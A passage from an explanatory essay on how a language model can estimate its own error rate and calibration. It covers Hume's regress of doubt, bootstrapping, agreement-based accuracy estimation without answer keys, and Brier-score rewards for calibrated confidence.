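But 0.855 is the probability that the answer is right and that the estimate is also sound. The answer can still be right if the estimate is unsound, so we have to add this possibility:

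P(right) = P(right given sound) × P(sound) + P(right given unsound) × P(unsound).

A model might estimate that its answer has a 0.95 chance of being right, and that this estimate has a 0.9 chance of being sound. If the answer has a 0.5 chance of being right when the estimate is unsound, its overall chance of being right is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.905. If the 0.5 is instead 0.99, perhaps because the model's unsound estimates are usually too cautious, the overall chance is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.954, so doubting the estimate makes the model slightly more confident.

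Roush, Allen and Herbert (2012), in *Skepticism about Reasoning*, use this formula to show that doubting one's reasoning can either lower or raise a credence. In one example, someone has a credence of 0.9, thinks there is an 80% chance they reasoned well, and thinks the credence should be 0.6 if they didn't. The doubt lowers the credence to 0.84. In another, someone has a credence of 0.8, thinks there is a 70% chance they reasoned well, and thinks the credence should be 0.95 if they didn't. The doubt raises the credence to about 0.85.

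The same problem affects Hume's later steps. Suppose I lower my confidence because I doubt my reasoning, and then begin to doubt whether I should have. This seems to be a reason to restore some of my original confidence, as John Vickers assumes in his reconstruction of the argument. Hume's claim that every step lowers confidence requires every error to be one of overconfidence. Roush and colleagues argue that logic can't establish this. People may have evidence that they tend to be overconfident, but it comes from their track record, not from the fact that anyone can make mistakes.

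Even if each doubt lowers confidence, the reductions need not add up to a total loss. Reductions of 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on, each half the last, never add up to more than 0.2. Hume assumes that nothing finite can survive an endless series of reductions, which is true if they are all the same size but not in general.

### Where endless doubting leads

To see the effect of many doubts, we can give the model a series of checks, each assessing the one before it. A check is sound with probability 0.9 if the next check is sound, and with probability 0.5 if the next check is unsound. The model stops doubting at the last check, which it assumes is sound. The table gives the resulting probability that the answer is right.

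| Number of doubts | If an unsound estimate means a 0.5 chance of being right | If it means a 0.99 chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9500 | 0.9500 |
| 1 | 0.9050 | 0.9540 |
| 2 | 0.8870 | 0.9556 |
| 3 | 0.8798 | 0.9562 |
| 4 | 0.8769 | 0.9565 |
| No end | 0.8750 | 0.9567 |

Each new doubt has only 40% of the effect of the one before, because it affects the answer only through all the earlier checks. Some philosophers use this to repair Hume's argument. As the doubts continue, the effect of each further doubt shrinks to nothing, while the probability settles at a definite value. Hume may have confused the shrinking effect with a shrinking probability, which would be understandable given how undeveloped probability theory was in his day.

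Multiplying would be correct, and the probability would fall to 0, if an unsound estimate guaranteed a wrong answer and an unsound check guaranteed that the judgment it assessed was unsound. But a bad check can easily approve a good answer, and it would be strange for a model to assume otherwise. A probability of 0 would also be an odd way to express doubt, since it implies certainty that the peace does not date from 1648. Millican notes in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason* that for Hume, zero instead means having no belief either way.

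Doubt might make an estimate vaguer without lowering it. Roush and colleagues also consider this version, in which someone starts 95% sure that the objective probability of a claim lies between 0.80 and 0.85. Both ends of this range are uncertain, so the person widens it, then doubts the new ends and widens it again. Eventually the range may run from 0 to 1, which would be a kind of extinction of belief. But whether this happens also depends on how much the range widens each time. If both ends move outward by 0.02, then 0.01, then 0.005 and so on, the range never extends beyond 0.76 to 0.89. Reflection could also reveal that the original range was too wide.

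### Whether reason requires another step

Millican makes a more basic objection, that reason doesn't oblige us to keep going. He thinks Hume's critics and defenders have both missed this because they discuss the argument without specific examples. In his example, someone has to solve a quadratic equation and will lose $1,000 if the answer is wrong. If they have got 95% of such equations right in the past, a fair price for insurance against a mistake is $50. So they have a good practical reason to consider their own reliability, and a record that helps them do it.

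The next step, asking how reliable they are at estimating their reliability, is much harder to justify. Millican argues that it would require new information, such as statistics on how their earlier estimates turned out. Suppose a developer has compared a model's predicted and actual accuracy on many batches of equations, and found the predictions 3 percentage points too high on average. The model should then lower its estimate from 95% to 92%, and the fair price rises to $80. Without such data, the model's estimate might still be wrong, but there is no reason to prefer $80 to $50 or $20.

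Millican doubts that the data, even when they exist, will usually affect anything more than one level down. If the model learns that its accuracy is 92%, that changes what it should pay for insurance, but it will probably still give the same solution to the equation. He finds it very hard to imagine a realistic case where anyone would have good reason to go further. He also suggests that Hume came to see the problem, since the argument is missing from his *Enquiry* of 1748, which uses many more examples than the *Treatise*.

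A lack of data doesn't make an estimate reliable, as a sceptic could point out, and a model with little evidence about its own accuracy should say so. But this alone doesn't show that its confidence should fall, because unknown errors could lie in either direction. Hume himself judged our reliability by our past successes and failures, and by that method it would be strange if someone with an excellent record had to end up with no confidence at all.

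The regress also gives no reason to think that a self-estimate is undefined, since the model's answer is right or wrong however many times the model doubts itself. The difficulty is finding the figures for the calculations. Cal can turn a confidence of 0.9 into 0.7 only if the model has some evidence that its calibration curve is 0.7 at that confidence, and the effect of doubting an estimate depends on how often answers are right when such estimates are unsound. Reflection alone doesn't supply these figures. Dawid's forecaster, whose coherence made him certain of his own calibration, could not have found them by examining his credences. If a model learns its calibration curve by marking its own answers, the mistakes that led to its errors may also keep it from noticing them.

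## Estimating errors without an answer key

Suppose a model marks its 100 answers by comparing each one with what it believes. It believes that the Peace of Westphalia dates from 1648, so it marks "1648" as correct, and it treats the other 99 answers the same way. Any model that used this method would give itself full marks, however many of its answers were wrong.

### A test that no model can fail

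Philosophers call this kind of self-assessment bootstrapping. The usual example is from Jonathan Vogel (2000). In *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, Barnett (2013) describes it day by day. Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge, but she has no reason to think it reliable and no other way to tell how much fuel she has. On the first day the gauge reads "full", so she believes the tank is full and notes that the gauge was right. On the second day it reads "¼", so she believes the tank is a quarter full and again notes that the gauge was right. After ten days she concludes that the gauge has a perfect record and must be reliable.

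Most philosophers agree that something is wrong here, but the mistake is hard to locate. If Roxanne is justified in believing that the tank is full, and she can see that the gauge reads "full", she can conclude that the gauge is right today. Ten correct readings in a row are then good evidence that it is reliable. Barnett thinks Roxanne should not have believed the first reading, because nobody is justified in trusting a source without a prior reason to think it reliable. Others think we can sometimes trust a source before checking it, but they then have to reject one of Roxanne's later steps, each of which looks like ordinary reasoning.

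Vogel aimed his example at reliabilism about knowledge, but *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* points out that it is easily adapted to reliabilism about justification. If a reliable process is enough to justify a belief, Roxanne's beliefs about her fuel are justified, and she seems able to prove that the gauge is reliable without checking it against anything else. A model with a reliable way of answering questions could do the same by marking its own answers. The philosopher Stewart Cohen, who raised a similar problem in 2002, argues that it affects any theory that lets people have justified beliefs before they have a reason to trust the process that produced them.

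Bootstrapping can't estimate an error rate, whichever side of this dispute is right. A gauge stuck on "full" would also have scored ten out of ten. Suppose a user thinks a model is equally likely to be 90% or 60% accurate, and the model then marks all its own answers correct. The user should still think the two equally likely, because the model would have done this at either accuracy. To learn anything about the model's accuracy, the user needs a check that an unreliable model might fail.

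Barnett's other example is slightly more informative. Raymond visits an island where knights answer every yes-or-no question correctly, knaves answer every one incorrectly, and fools answer at random. He asks a stranger, "Are you a knight?" The stranger says yes, and Raymond believes him. A fool would have said yes only half the time, so if the three types are equally common, the chance that the stranger is a fool falls from one in three to one in five. But a knight and a knave would both have said yes, so the answer doesn't help Raymond tell them apart. Much better methods of estimating errors have the same problem.

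### What contradictions reveal

Inconsistent answers can narrow down a model's error rate without an answer key. Suppose someone asks a model the same yes-or-no question 100 times, and it answers "yes" 70 times and "no" 30 times. Its error rate on this question is 30% if the correct answer is yes and 70% if it is no. The model can work out these two possibilities itself without knowing which answer is correct.

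Questions with more than two possible answers work in a similar way. If a model dates an event to 1648 in 60 of 100 replies, to 1649 in 25 and to 1658 in 15, its error rate is at least 40%. The rate is 40%, 75% or 85% if one of those dates is correct, and 100% if none is. When researchers use agreement between repeated answers as a signal of confidence, they also assume that a model's most common answer tends to be correct.

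Answers to different questions can contradict each other too. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data: A Probabilistic Logic Approach* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) uses the fact that nothing is both a city and an animal. If a system puts the same phrase in both categories, at least one of the two answers is wrong. A model that did this with 12 out of 100 phrases would have given at least 12 wrong answers out of 200, since it answers two questions per phrase. Its error rate would be at least 6%.

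However, a model that never contradicts itself can still be wrong about everything. If it had answered "yes" all 100 times, its error rate on that question would be either 0% or 100%, and it would be impossible to tell which from the answers alone.

*The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) considers a judge, meaning any person or program that answers questions, who takes a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions for which we have no answer key. A full evaluation would record how many of the correct answers are "yes", how many of those the judge got right, and how many of the rest the judge got right. There are 167,668,501 possible evaluations. Counting the judge's own yeses and noes eliminates more than 99.8% of them, leaving about a quarter of a million. Yet the error rate could still be anything from 0% to 100%, because any number of the judge's yeses and any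 number of the noes could be wrong.

Even one fact about the answer key can narrow this range. Suppose exactly half of the correct answers are "yes", and the judge answered "yes" to 700 of the 1,000 questions. At least 200 of those "yes" answers must be wrong, so the error rate is at least 20%.

A second judge provides more evidence. If two judges disagree on 26 of 100 yes-or-no questions, exactly one of them is wrong each time. On the other 74 questions they are either both right or both wrong. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, express this as an equation:

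agreement rate = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂,

where e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates and e₁₂ is the share of questions that both judges get wrong. We can observe the left side without a key. To calculate the individual error rates, we need some way to find out how often the judges are wrong together.

### Recovering three accuracies

The simplest way is to assume that the judges' errors are independent, and that each judge is equally likely to err whether the correct answer is yes or no. Two judges with accuracies p and q then agree at the rate

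pq + (1 − p)(1 − q),

because they agree when both are right and when both are wrong. Suppose three judges, A, B and C, have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7.

| Pair | Both right | Both wrong | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.74 |
| A and C | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 | 0.66 |
| B and C | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 0.62 |

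Now suppose we know only the last column. To recover the accuracies, we define a judge's edge as twice the judge's accuracy minus 1. A perfect judge has an edge of 1, a judge who tosses a coin has 0, and a judge who is always wrong has −1. If two judges have edges u and v, the formula above simplifies to (1 + uv)/2, so doubling their agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives the product of their edges.

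This product is 0.48 for A and B, 0.32 for A and C, and 0.24 for B and C. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves the square of A's edge:

0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

A's edge is therefore 0.8, which means an accuracy of 0.9. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives edges of 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C, or accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7. We have recovered all three accuracies without learning the correct answer to any question.

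Two judges would not be enough. An agreement rate of 0.74 fits accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8, of 1 and 0.74, or of about 0.85 for both judges. In *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (2016), Steinhardt and Liang noted that two independent sources of evidence leave the error rate undetermined in general, and proved that three are enough under mild further conditions, even for questions with more than two possible answers.

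Measured agreement rates also vary by chance. On 100 questions, an agreement rate that is really 0.74 can easily come out at 0.70 or 0.78. If the other two rates were exact, these results would put A's accuracy at about 0.87 or 0.93. The calculation can even give an accuracy above 100%, which means either that the sample was unlucky or that the assumptions are false. For example, agreement rates of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 imply that A is right 105% of the time.

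### The solution in which every judge is a knave

The square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8. A's accuracy would then be 0.1, B's would be 0.2 and C's would be 0.3. These judges would produce exactly the same agreement rates. For example, A and B would agree 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74 of the time. So we can't tell from agreement rates alone whether the judges are mostly right or mostly wrong. More questions wouldn't help, because both solutions would still fit the data equally well.

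Steinhardt and Liang illustrate this with a model that learns to tell images of the digit 0 from images of the digit 1. If the meanings of "0" and "1" were then swapped, every correct answer would become wrong, but the images and the model's answers would stay the same.

We therefore have to assume something about how the judges compare with chance. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell require each judge to have an error rate below 50%. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) requires only that more than half of the judges beat chance. In the example, knowing that A beats chance would be enough, since the agreement rates would then show that B and C do too. The assumption is usually safe, but the answers can't confirm it because it is about how they relate to the truth.

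### When one kind of question is harder

The assumption that judges err equally often on questions whose answer is "yes" and questions whose answer is "no" is easier to overlook. Corrada-Emmanuel criticizes Platanios and his co-authors for multiplying the judges' overall error rates. Judges may err independently within each kind of question without erring independently overall.

Suppose half of the correct answers are "yes", and three judges each miss 40% of these but never make a mistake on the others. Each has an error rate of 20%. If their misses on the "yes" questions are independent, any two judges will both be wrong on 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 8% of all questions, twice the 4% predicted by multiplying their overall error rates. They will agree 76% of the time, and the three-judge calculation will give an accuracy of about 86% instead of 80%. The formula that Platanios and his co-authors use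 does follow from their assumption that errors are independent over all questions. But that assumption is stronger than it looks, because it fails here even though the judges' errors are independent within the "yes" questions.

Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger's method avoids this problem. Suppose we score each "yes" as 1 and each "no" as −1. Two judges' scores multiply to 1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree, so the average product in this example is 0.76 − 0.24 = 0.52. Each judge says "yes" to only 30% of the questions, so each has an average score of −0.4. Part of their agreement comes from this shared tendency to say "no". Subtracting the product of their average scores, 0.16, leaves 0.36. The square root of 0.36 is 0.6, which is the edge of a judge who is right 80% of the time, as these judges are. If the correct answers aren't evenly split between "yes" and "no", the method first has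 to estimate the split, which it can do from how three judges' answers vary together. The method's errors shrink with the square root of the number of questions, so quadrupling the number of questions halves them.

Work on this problem goes back to 1979, when Dawid and Skene considered how to estimate doctors' error rates from their assessments of patients' files without knowing the correct assessments. They modelled each doctor's errors separately for each correct answer. Their procedure typically starts with a provisional answer key, such as the majority opinion on each file, and uses it to estimate how often each doctor errs. It then uses these error rates to revise the key, giving more weight to the better doctors, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize.

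This resembles Chisholm's wheel, where we need a good method to identify the truths and need the truths to identify a good method. The procedure goes around the wheel many times and can still end up close to the right figures, because the assumption of independent errors limits which combinations of answer key and error rates fit the answers. However, Jaffe and his co-authors explain that it may stop at a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

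### Judges who share their mistakes

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail when the judges are language models. Suppose two judges are copies of a model that is right 70% of the time, and a third, independent judge is right 90% of the time. If the copies always give the same answer, they agree with each other 100% of the time and with the third judge 66% of the time. The calculation then puts the copies' accuracy at 100% and the better judge's at 66%. With three copies, all the agreement rates are 100%, so the calculation puts every copy's accuracy at 100% and is no better than Roxanne's test.

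Judges that are only partly alike can be misleading in a less obvious way. Suppose three judges share a misconception that makes them all wrong on 10% of the questions, and each errs independently on one in nine of the rest. Their true error rate is 20%, half of it from the shared misconception. Any two of them agree about 82% of the time, and the method estimates their error rate at about 10% because it misses the mistakes they share. Language models trained on overlapping text may well share such misconceptions.

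Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers*, showed that we can sometimes detect dependence without a key. The idea requires at least four judges. Suppose a fourth judge, D, joins A, B and C and has the same accuracy as C, so the four edges are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4. If all the errors are independent, the product for A and B times the product for C and D should equal the product for A and C times the product for B and D:

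0.48 × 0.16 = 0.32 × 0.24 = 0.0768.

If D is a copy of C, the product for C and D rises from 0.16 to 1, and the left side becomes 0.48. The mismatch shows that some of the judges are not independent. Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues use a more robust version of this check to sort judges into groups. They applied it to a competition for detecting DNA mutations, with more than 100 programs from laboratories around the world. The check detected strong dependencies like those found using the organizers' published answers.

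The check works only if some judges are more closely related than others. If four equally accurate judges all shared the misconception described above, every pair would agree equally often, and the two sides of the equation would be equal. In the model that Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues propose, each group of judges gets its information from a hidden source, which it reproduces imperfectly. If all the judges depend on the same source, the data look just as they would if the judges were independent and the source were the truth. For example, if every judge learned history from the same reference book, the method would measure how closely they follow the book, even where it is wrong.

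A single model might still provide independent evidence about its own answers. Steinhardt and Liang divide the input into three parts and require only that the parts be independent once we know the correct answer. A model that classifies web pages might, for example, make separate predictions from a page's address, its text and the links to it. Their method then estimates the model's error even if the new pages are very different from those used in training. But the parts are often related even once we know the answer. People write the digit 4 in several ways, for instance, and the style affects every part of the image. Steinhardt and Liang can allow for this, but only with more detailed assumptions about the kinds of 4.

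### How close the estimates come

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell tested their method on NELL, a system at Carnegie Mellon University that learned facts from web pages. For each of 15 categories, such as "river" or "bird", four classifiers judged whether a phrase belonged to it. One classifier used the phrase's spelling, and the others used the adjectives, the verbs or the longer phrases that appeared near it. The researchers had about 19,000 to 22,000 examples per category labeled with the correct answer. They estimated each classifier's error rate from how often the classifiers agreed, without using the labels, and then used the labels to check the estimates.

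The first estimates came from three of the classifiers, under the assumption that their errors were independent. These estimates missed the true error rates by an average of 2.82 percentage points, and some fell outside the possible range. NELL's designers had tried hard to make the classifiers err independently but had not succeeded. On average, the share of phrases that two classifiers both got wrong differed from the share expected under independence by about eight times the expected share.

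The researchers then dropped the strict assumption. With four classifiers, the agreement rates for pairs and larger groups give 11 equations for 15 unknown error rates, including the joint ones. Infinitely many solutions can fit such a system, so they chose the one in which the errors were as close to independent as possible. This reduced the average gap between estimated and true error rates to 0.49 points, and to 0.82 points with only 50 examples per category. It also ranked the four classifiers correctly in all 15 categories.

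In their second, harder test, eight people read a chapter of a Harry Potter novel in a brain scanner, and classifiers had to identify which of two passages matched a 40-second recording of brain activity. The estimated error rates were off by an average of 11 percentage points with four classifiers and 4.4 with eight.

These results show that the method can work well when errors are roughly independent, but the 0.49 depended on the researchers' preference for independent errors as well as on the agreement rates. They mention that they could instead have chosen the solution with the lowest error rates, which would have fitted the same agreement rates. They learned that their preference was a good one by checking against marked examples.

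### Marked old questions and unmarked new ones

Developers often have the correct answers to earlier questions and need to predict a model's accuracy on new ones. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) assumed that the developer knows everything about the old questions and their correct answers, and everything about the new questions except the answers. They proved that even then, no method can work out the accuracy of an arbitrary model on the new questions unless the developer's assumptions, together with this information, determine how probable each answer is to each new question.

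To see the difficulty, suppose a model diagnoses flu whenever a patient has a cough. In the labeled data, 45 of 50 patients with flu have a cough, as do 15 of 50 patients without flu, so the model diagnoses 80 of the 100 patients correctly. At a new clinic, 75% of patients have a cough, and nobody knows which patients have flu.

The developer might assume that a cough is just as strong a sign of flu as before. In the marked data the model was right about 75% of patients with a cough and 87.5% of those without, so its accuracy at the new clinic would be 0.75 × 75% + 0.25 × 87.5%, or about 78%. Or the developer might assume that flu causes a cough just as often as before and the clinic has more flu. For 75% of patients to have a cough, 75% must have flu. The model is right about 90% of patients with flu and 70% of those without, so its accuracy would be 85%. Both assumptions fit everything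 the developer can observe. Garg and colleagues use a similar example to show that no single method of estimating accuracy can be right in both situations.

The three-judge assumptions determine the probability that the correct answer is "yes" for every pattern of judges' answers, as the theorem requires, but they leave uncertain which answer is correct in each case. Suppose that half of the correct answers are "yes" and that judges A, B and C again have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If all three say "yes", the chance that they are right is about 99%. If A says "yes" while B and C say "no", the chance that the correct answer is "yes" is about 49%.

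The theorem is also limited to claims about arbitrary models. If we know that a model guesses at random, as in the earlier multiple-choice example, we can calculate its accuracy without assuming anything about the correct answers.

Garg and colleagues also propose a practical method that uses the model's own confidence. Suppose the model is right on 80% of the marked questions. The developer finds the confidence level that 80% of those answers exceed, say 0.65. If 72% of the new answers exceed 0.65, the developer predicts an accuracy of 72%. In tests on image and text data, these predictions were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The method assumes that the same cut-off will suit the new questions, and Garg and colleagues accept that it must fail when the questions change in certain ways.

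The theorem covers every possible method, so later researchers can only add assumptions or pursue a weaker goal than estimating accuracy. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does both, so it doesn't contradict the theorem. It assumes that a second model is calibrated and uses that model to improve the first model's confidence, without estimating how often the first model is right.

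### A calibrated reference

In Kong and colleagues' example, two forecasters estimate the chance that an investment will double in value. The first says 10% half the time and 70% the other half, an average of 40%. The second, which they call the reference, always says 50% and is known to be calibrated, so the investment must double half the time. The first forecaster's average is therefore 10 percentage points too low, and we can work this out without knowing any of the outcomes.

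Anyone who notices the conflict could profit from it, much as a bettor could exploit someone with incoherent credences. They could pay the first forecaster 10 or 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the investment doubles, then sell the ticket to the reference for 50 cents. They would gain 40 cents half the time and lose 20 cents the other half, for an average profit of 10 cents whatever the investment does. The two forecasters therefore can't both be calibrated, even if each is coherent.

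Kong and colleagues remove the conflict by changing the first forecaster's reports as little as possible. If we measure the change by squared distance, the best correction raises both reports by 10 points, to 20% and 80%. If the investment does double half the time, this correction is certain to improve the forecaster's Brier score by 0.01, however the successes are divided between the two groups of occasions. Suppose the investment doubles on 10% of the first group and 90% of the second. The original report of 10% was exactly right for the first group, so the correction makes it worse, but the improvement in the second group is larger.

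In general, the method guarantees an improvement when no possible answer key would make both forecasters calibrated. If some key would, the method has nothing to correct. Suppose the first forecaster had said 20% and 80% from the start. Its average would have matched the reference, so the method would have changed nothing, even if the investment actually doubled on 80% of the first group of occasions and 20% of the second. So a conflict proves that at least one forecaster is miscalibrated, but the absence of a conflict doesn't show that either is calibrated.

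Kong and colleagues tested their method on three families of language models with about eight billion parameters (adjustable numbers) each. Each family includes a base model, trained only to predict text, and an "instruct" model, trained further to follow instructions. The instruct models were usually more accurate but also more overconfident, so they used the base models as references. The table gives the expected calibration error, in percentage points, on two multiple-choice tests. The last column gives the result of temperature scaling, a standard method that uses marked answers to adjust the confidence.

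| Model family | Test | Base model | Instruct model | After correction without a key | After correction with marked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | MMLU-Redux | 3.1 | 12.7 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | CommonsenseQA | 6.1 | 13.6 | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | MMLU-Redux | 2.1 | 25.3 | 13.4 | 3.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | CommonsenseQA | 3.6 | 21.0 | 10.5 | 4.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B | MMLU-Redux | 5.3 | 16.6 | 2.2 | 4.5 |
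| Ministral-3-8B | CommonsenseQA | 13.5 | 16.9 | 5.7 | 11.1 |

The correction reduced the calibration error by 47% to 87%, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. It did better than the method with marked answers in three of the six cases. It did much worse for LLaMA, whose base model gave many low-confidence answers and so, according to Kong and colleagues, was a less informative reference.

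### An assumption in place of a key

None of this works if the reference is badly miscalibrated. Suppose the reference is wrong and the investment in the example doubles only 40% of the time. The first forecaster's average was then correct, and raising its reports by 10 points makes its Brier score worse by 0.01. The correction helps only if the true rate is above 45%. Kong and colleagues prove more generally that the guaranteed improvement shrinks as the reference's calibration error grows, and can disappear.

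Kong and colleagues suggest judging whether the reference is calibrated by relying on prior knowledge about the models or checking a small set of marked answers. They don't use the marks to calculate the correction, but the marks help justify it.

A reference can be guaranteed to be calibrated without marking any answers. Kong and colleagues shuffled the options in each question and used a dummy reference that gave every option the same probability. With four options, each position then has a 25% chance of holding the correct answer, whichever option that is. But the dummy reference reduced calibration error much less than the base models did. Its calibration comes from the shuffling, so it contains no information about which questions are difficult for the model.

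In the three-judge calculation, someone who knows none of the correct answers can estimate how often each judge is wrong by assuming that the judges err independently and that each is right more than half the time. If those assumptions are true, the estimates are correct apart from sampling error. This is a counterexample to the circularity objection, according to which anyone who has the standard of correctness already has the right answers. The calculation does rely on a standard of correctness, because it assumes the judges are right more often than not, but this general claim about the judges is far less than a list of correct answers.

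A defender of the objection can ask why the judges' independence should be easier to establish than the correct answers. Corrada-Emmanuel similarly worries that if an evaluation method uses information beyond the judges' answers, someone has to check that information, then check the check, and so on, in a regress like Hume's. He proposes avoiding the regress by using the judges' answers only to rule out evaluations that are logically inconsistent with them. He concedes that showing an evaluation is true, rather than just consistent, requires the answer key.

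This is too strict for most purposes, since people can have good evidence for an assumption without proving it. They might know that three judges learned from different sources, or that the judges rarely made the same mistakes on earlier graded tests. A model that has only its own answers has much weaker evidence. It can find contradictions among those answers and so discover, for example, that its error rate on some question is at least 30%. But copies of the model are not independent judges, and their agreement will not reveal the errors they share.

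## What language models' confidence reports show

A language model usually has more information for estimating its error rate than its own answers, because its developers trained it on questions whose answers they knew and used those answers to adjust its parameters. When a user asks for the date of the Peace of Westphalia, the model can't consult the answer key, but its confidence may still reflect how often similar answers were right during training.

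Radiologists learn in much the same way. A radiologist estimates the chance that a shadow on a scan is a tumour, then later sees the biopsy result. After years of this, if nine in ten shadows of a certain kind have turned out to be tumours, she can say "90%" for a new patient with that kind of shadow before the biopsy. The circularity objection is only about what a model can check at the moment it reports, and leaves out what the model could have learned from earlier results.

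### A penalty that favours the right number

Suppose that in training a model reports a confidence c with each answer and then incurs a penalty of (c − Y)², where Y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. This is the Brier score for a single answer. If the answer has a chance p of being correct, the expected penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on c, and (c − p)² is zero only when c equals p. The report with the lowest expected penalty is therefore the chance of being correct. For an answer with a 0.7 chance:

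| Reported confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

Statisticians call a penalty with this property a proper scoring rule. The squaring matters because using the plain distance between c and Y would train the model to exaggerate its confidence. If an answer had a 70% chance of being correct, the average penalty would be 0.42 for a report of 0.7 but only 0.30 for a report of 1.

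As with the covered coin, an answer can have a chance of being correct even though it is already right or wrong. If a model can't tell 100 of its training answers apart and 70 of them are right, the total penalty for giving them all the same confidence c is 70(1 − c)² + 30c², which is lowest at c = 0.7. Training therefore pushes the model's confidence towards the share of correct answers among those it can't tell apart. This partly settles which population an estimate refers to, but that population also depends on which training questions the developers chose.

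### Training with the penalty

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used the penalty in reinforcement learning, where a model tries out answers and training reinforces those that earn a high reward. Developers of reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, commonly give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wild guess then carries no penalty, and the model's confidence has no effect on the reward. Damani and colleagues asked the model for a confidence with each answer and subtracted the penalty, (c − Y)², from the usual reward.

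If the model's reported confidence c equals p, the answer's true chance of being right, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p), which equals p². The expected reward is 0.49 for an answer with a 0.7 chance of being right and 0.09 for one with a 0.3 chance. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting that answer's true chance of being right.

The logarithmic scoring rule, though proper, would not work here. Its penalty is −ln(c) for a correct answer and −ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the reported confidence. If the model reports its confidence accurately, an answer with a 0.3 chance of being right has an expected penalty of about 0.61, so its expected reward is 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31. The model could do better by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and reporting a confidence of 0, for a reward of 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the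 squared penalty avoids this problem.

The researchers tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters. They trained the model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They had removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They then tested it on new HotpotQA questions and six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

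| Version of the model | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Six other sets: accuracy | Six other sets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Usual reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Usual reward minus penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On new questions from HotpotQA, the dataset it had trained on, the model was almost perfectly calibrated without access to the answers, and it was only about a point less accurate than the model trained with the usual reward. On the other datasets, its calibration error was less than half that model's but still seven times as high as on HotpotQA, so some of what it had learned about its own errors was specific to HotpotQA.

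A separate network that the researchers trained to predict which answers were right did nearly as well by this measure, with calibration errors of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 elsewhere. There is therefore fairly little evidence that a model gains much from judging its own answers rather than having another network judge them. The table also covers only one small model, though other researchers have taken up the approach. *RL-ARC* (2026) subtracts a similar Brier penalty from the reward and also has the model report its confidence in its reasoning.

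### Predicting success before answering

Influential experiments by Kadavath and colleagues in 2022 tested models with up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models assigned well-calibrated probabilities to the letters. Calibration improved with model size and with a few worked examples in the prompt. But replacing one of the options with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse.

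The researchers also trained models to predict the probability that they would answer a question correctly, before proposing any answer. They called this probability P(IK), for "I know". The correct value is the share of the model's sampled answers that are right, so if a model gets a question right in 30 of 100 attempts, its P(IK) should be 0.3. A single question can therefore have an error rate anywhere between 0% and 100%, measured over repeated attempts at it.

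Models learned to predict well whether they could answer the kinds of question used in training. When Kadavath and colleagues trained a model only on trivia and tested it on arithmetic, computer code and story completion, it still tended to give higher probabilities to questions it could answer. But these probabilities were often poorly calibrated, meaning they did not match how often it answered correctly.

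Researchers usually measure ranking with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means every correct answer ranks above every wrong one, and random confidences would give about 0.5. In the earlier example of 100 answers, the correct answer has the higher confidence in about 50% of such pairs and the same confidence in about 41%, so the AUROC is about 0.71. Halving every confidence would ruin the model's calibration but leave the AUROC unchanged.

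A model might predict its own success just by recognizing which questions are hard for everyone. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability that had learned from different texts. Each was slightly better at predicting its own success than the other's. Much of a model's apparent self-knowledge may therefore be knowledge of which questions are hard. That would be enough for a calibrated estimate of its own error rate, but the estimate could miss errors that only that model makes.

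### What later training does to calibration

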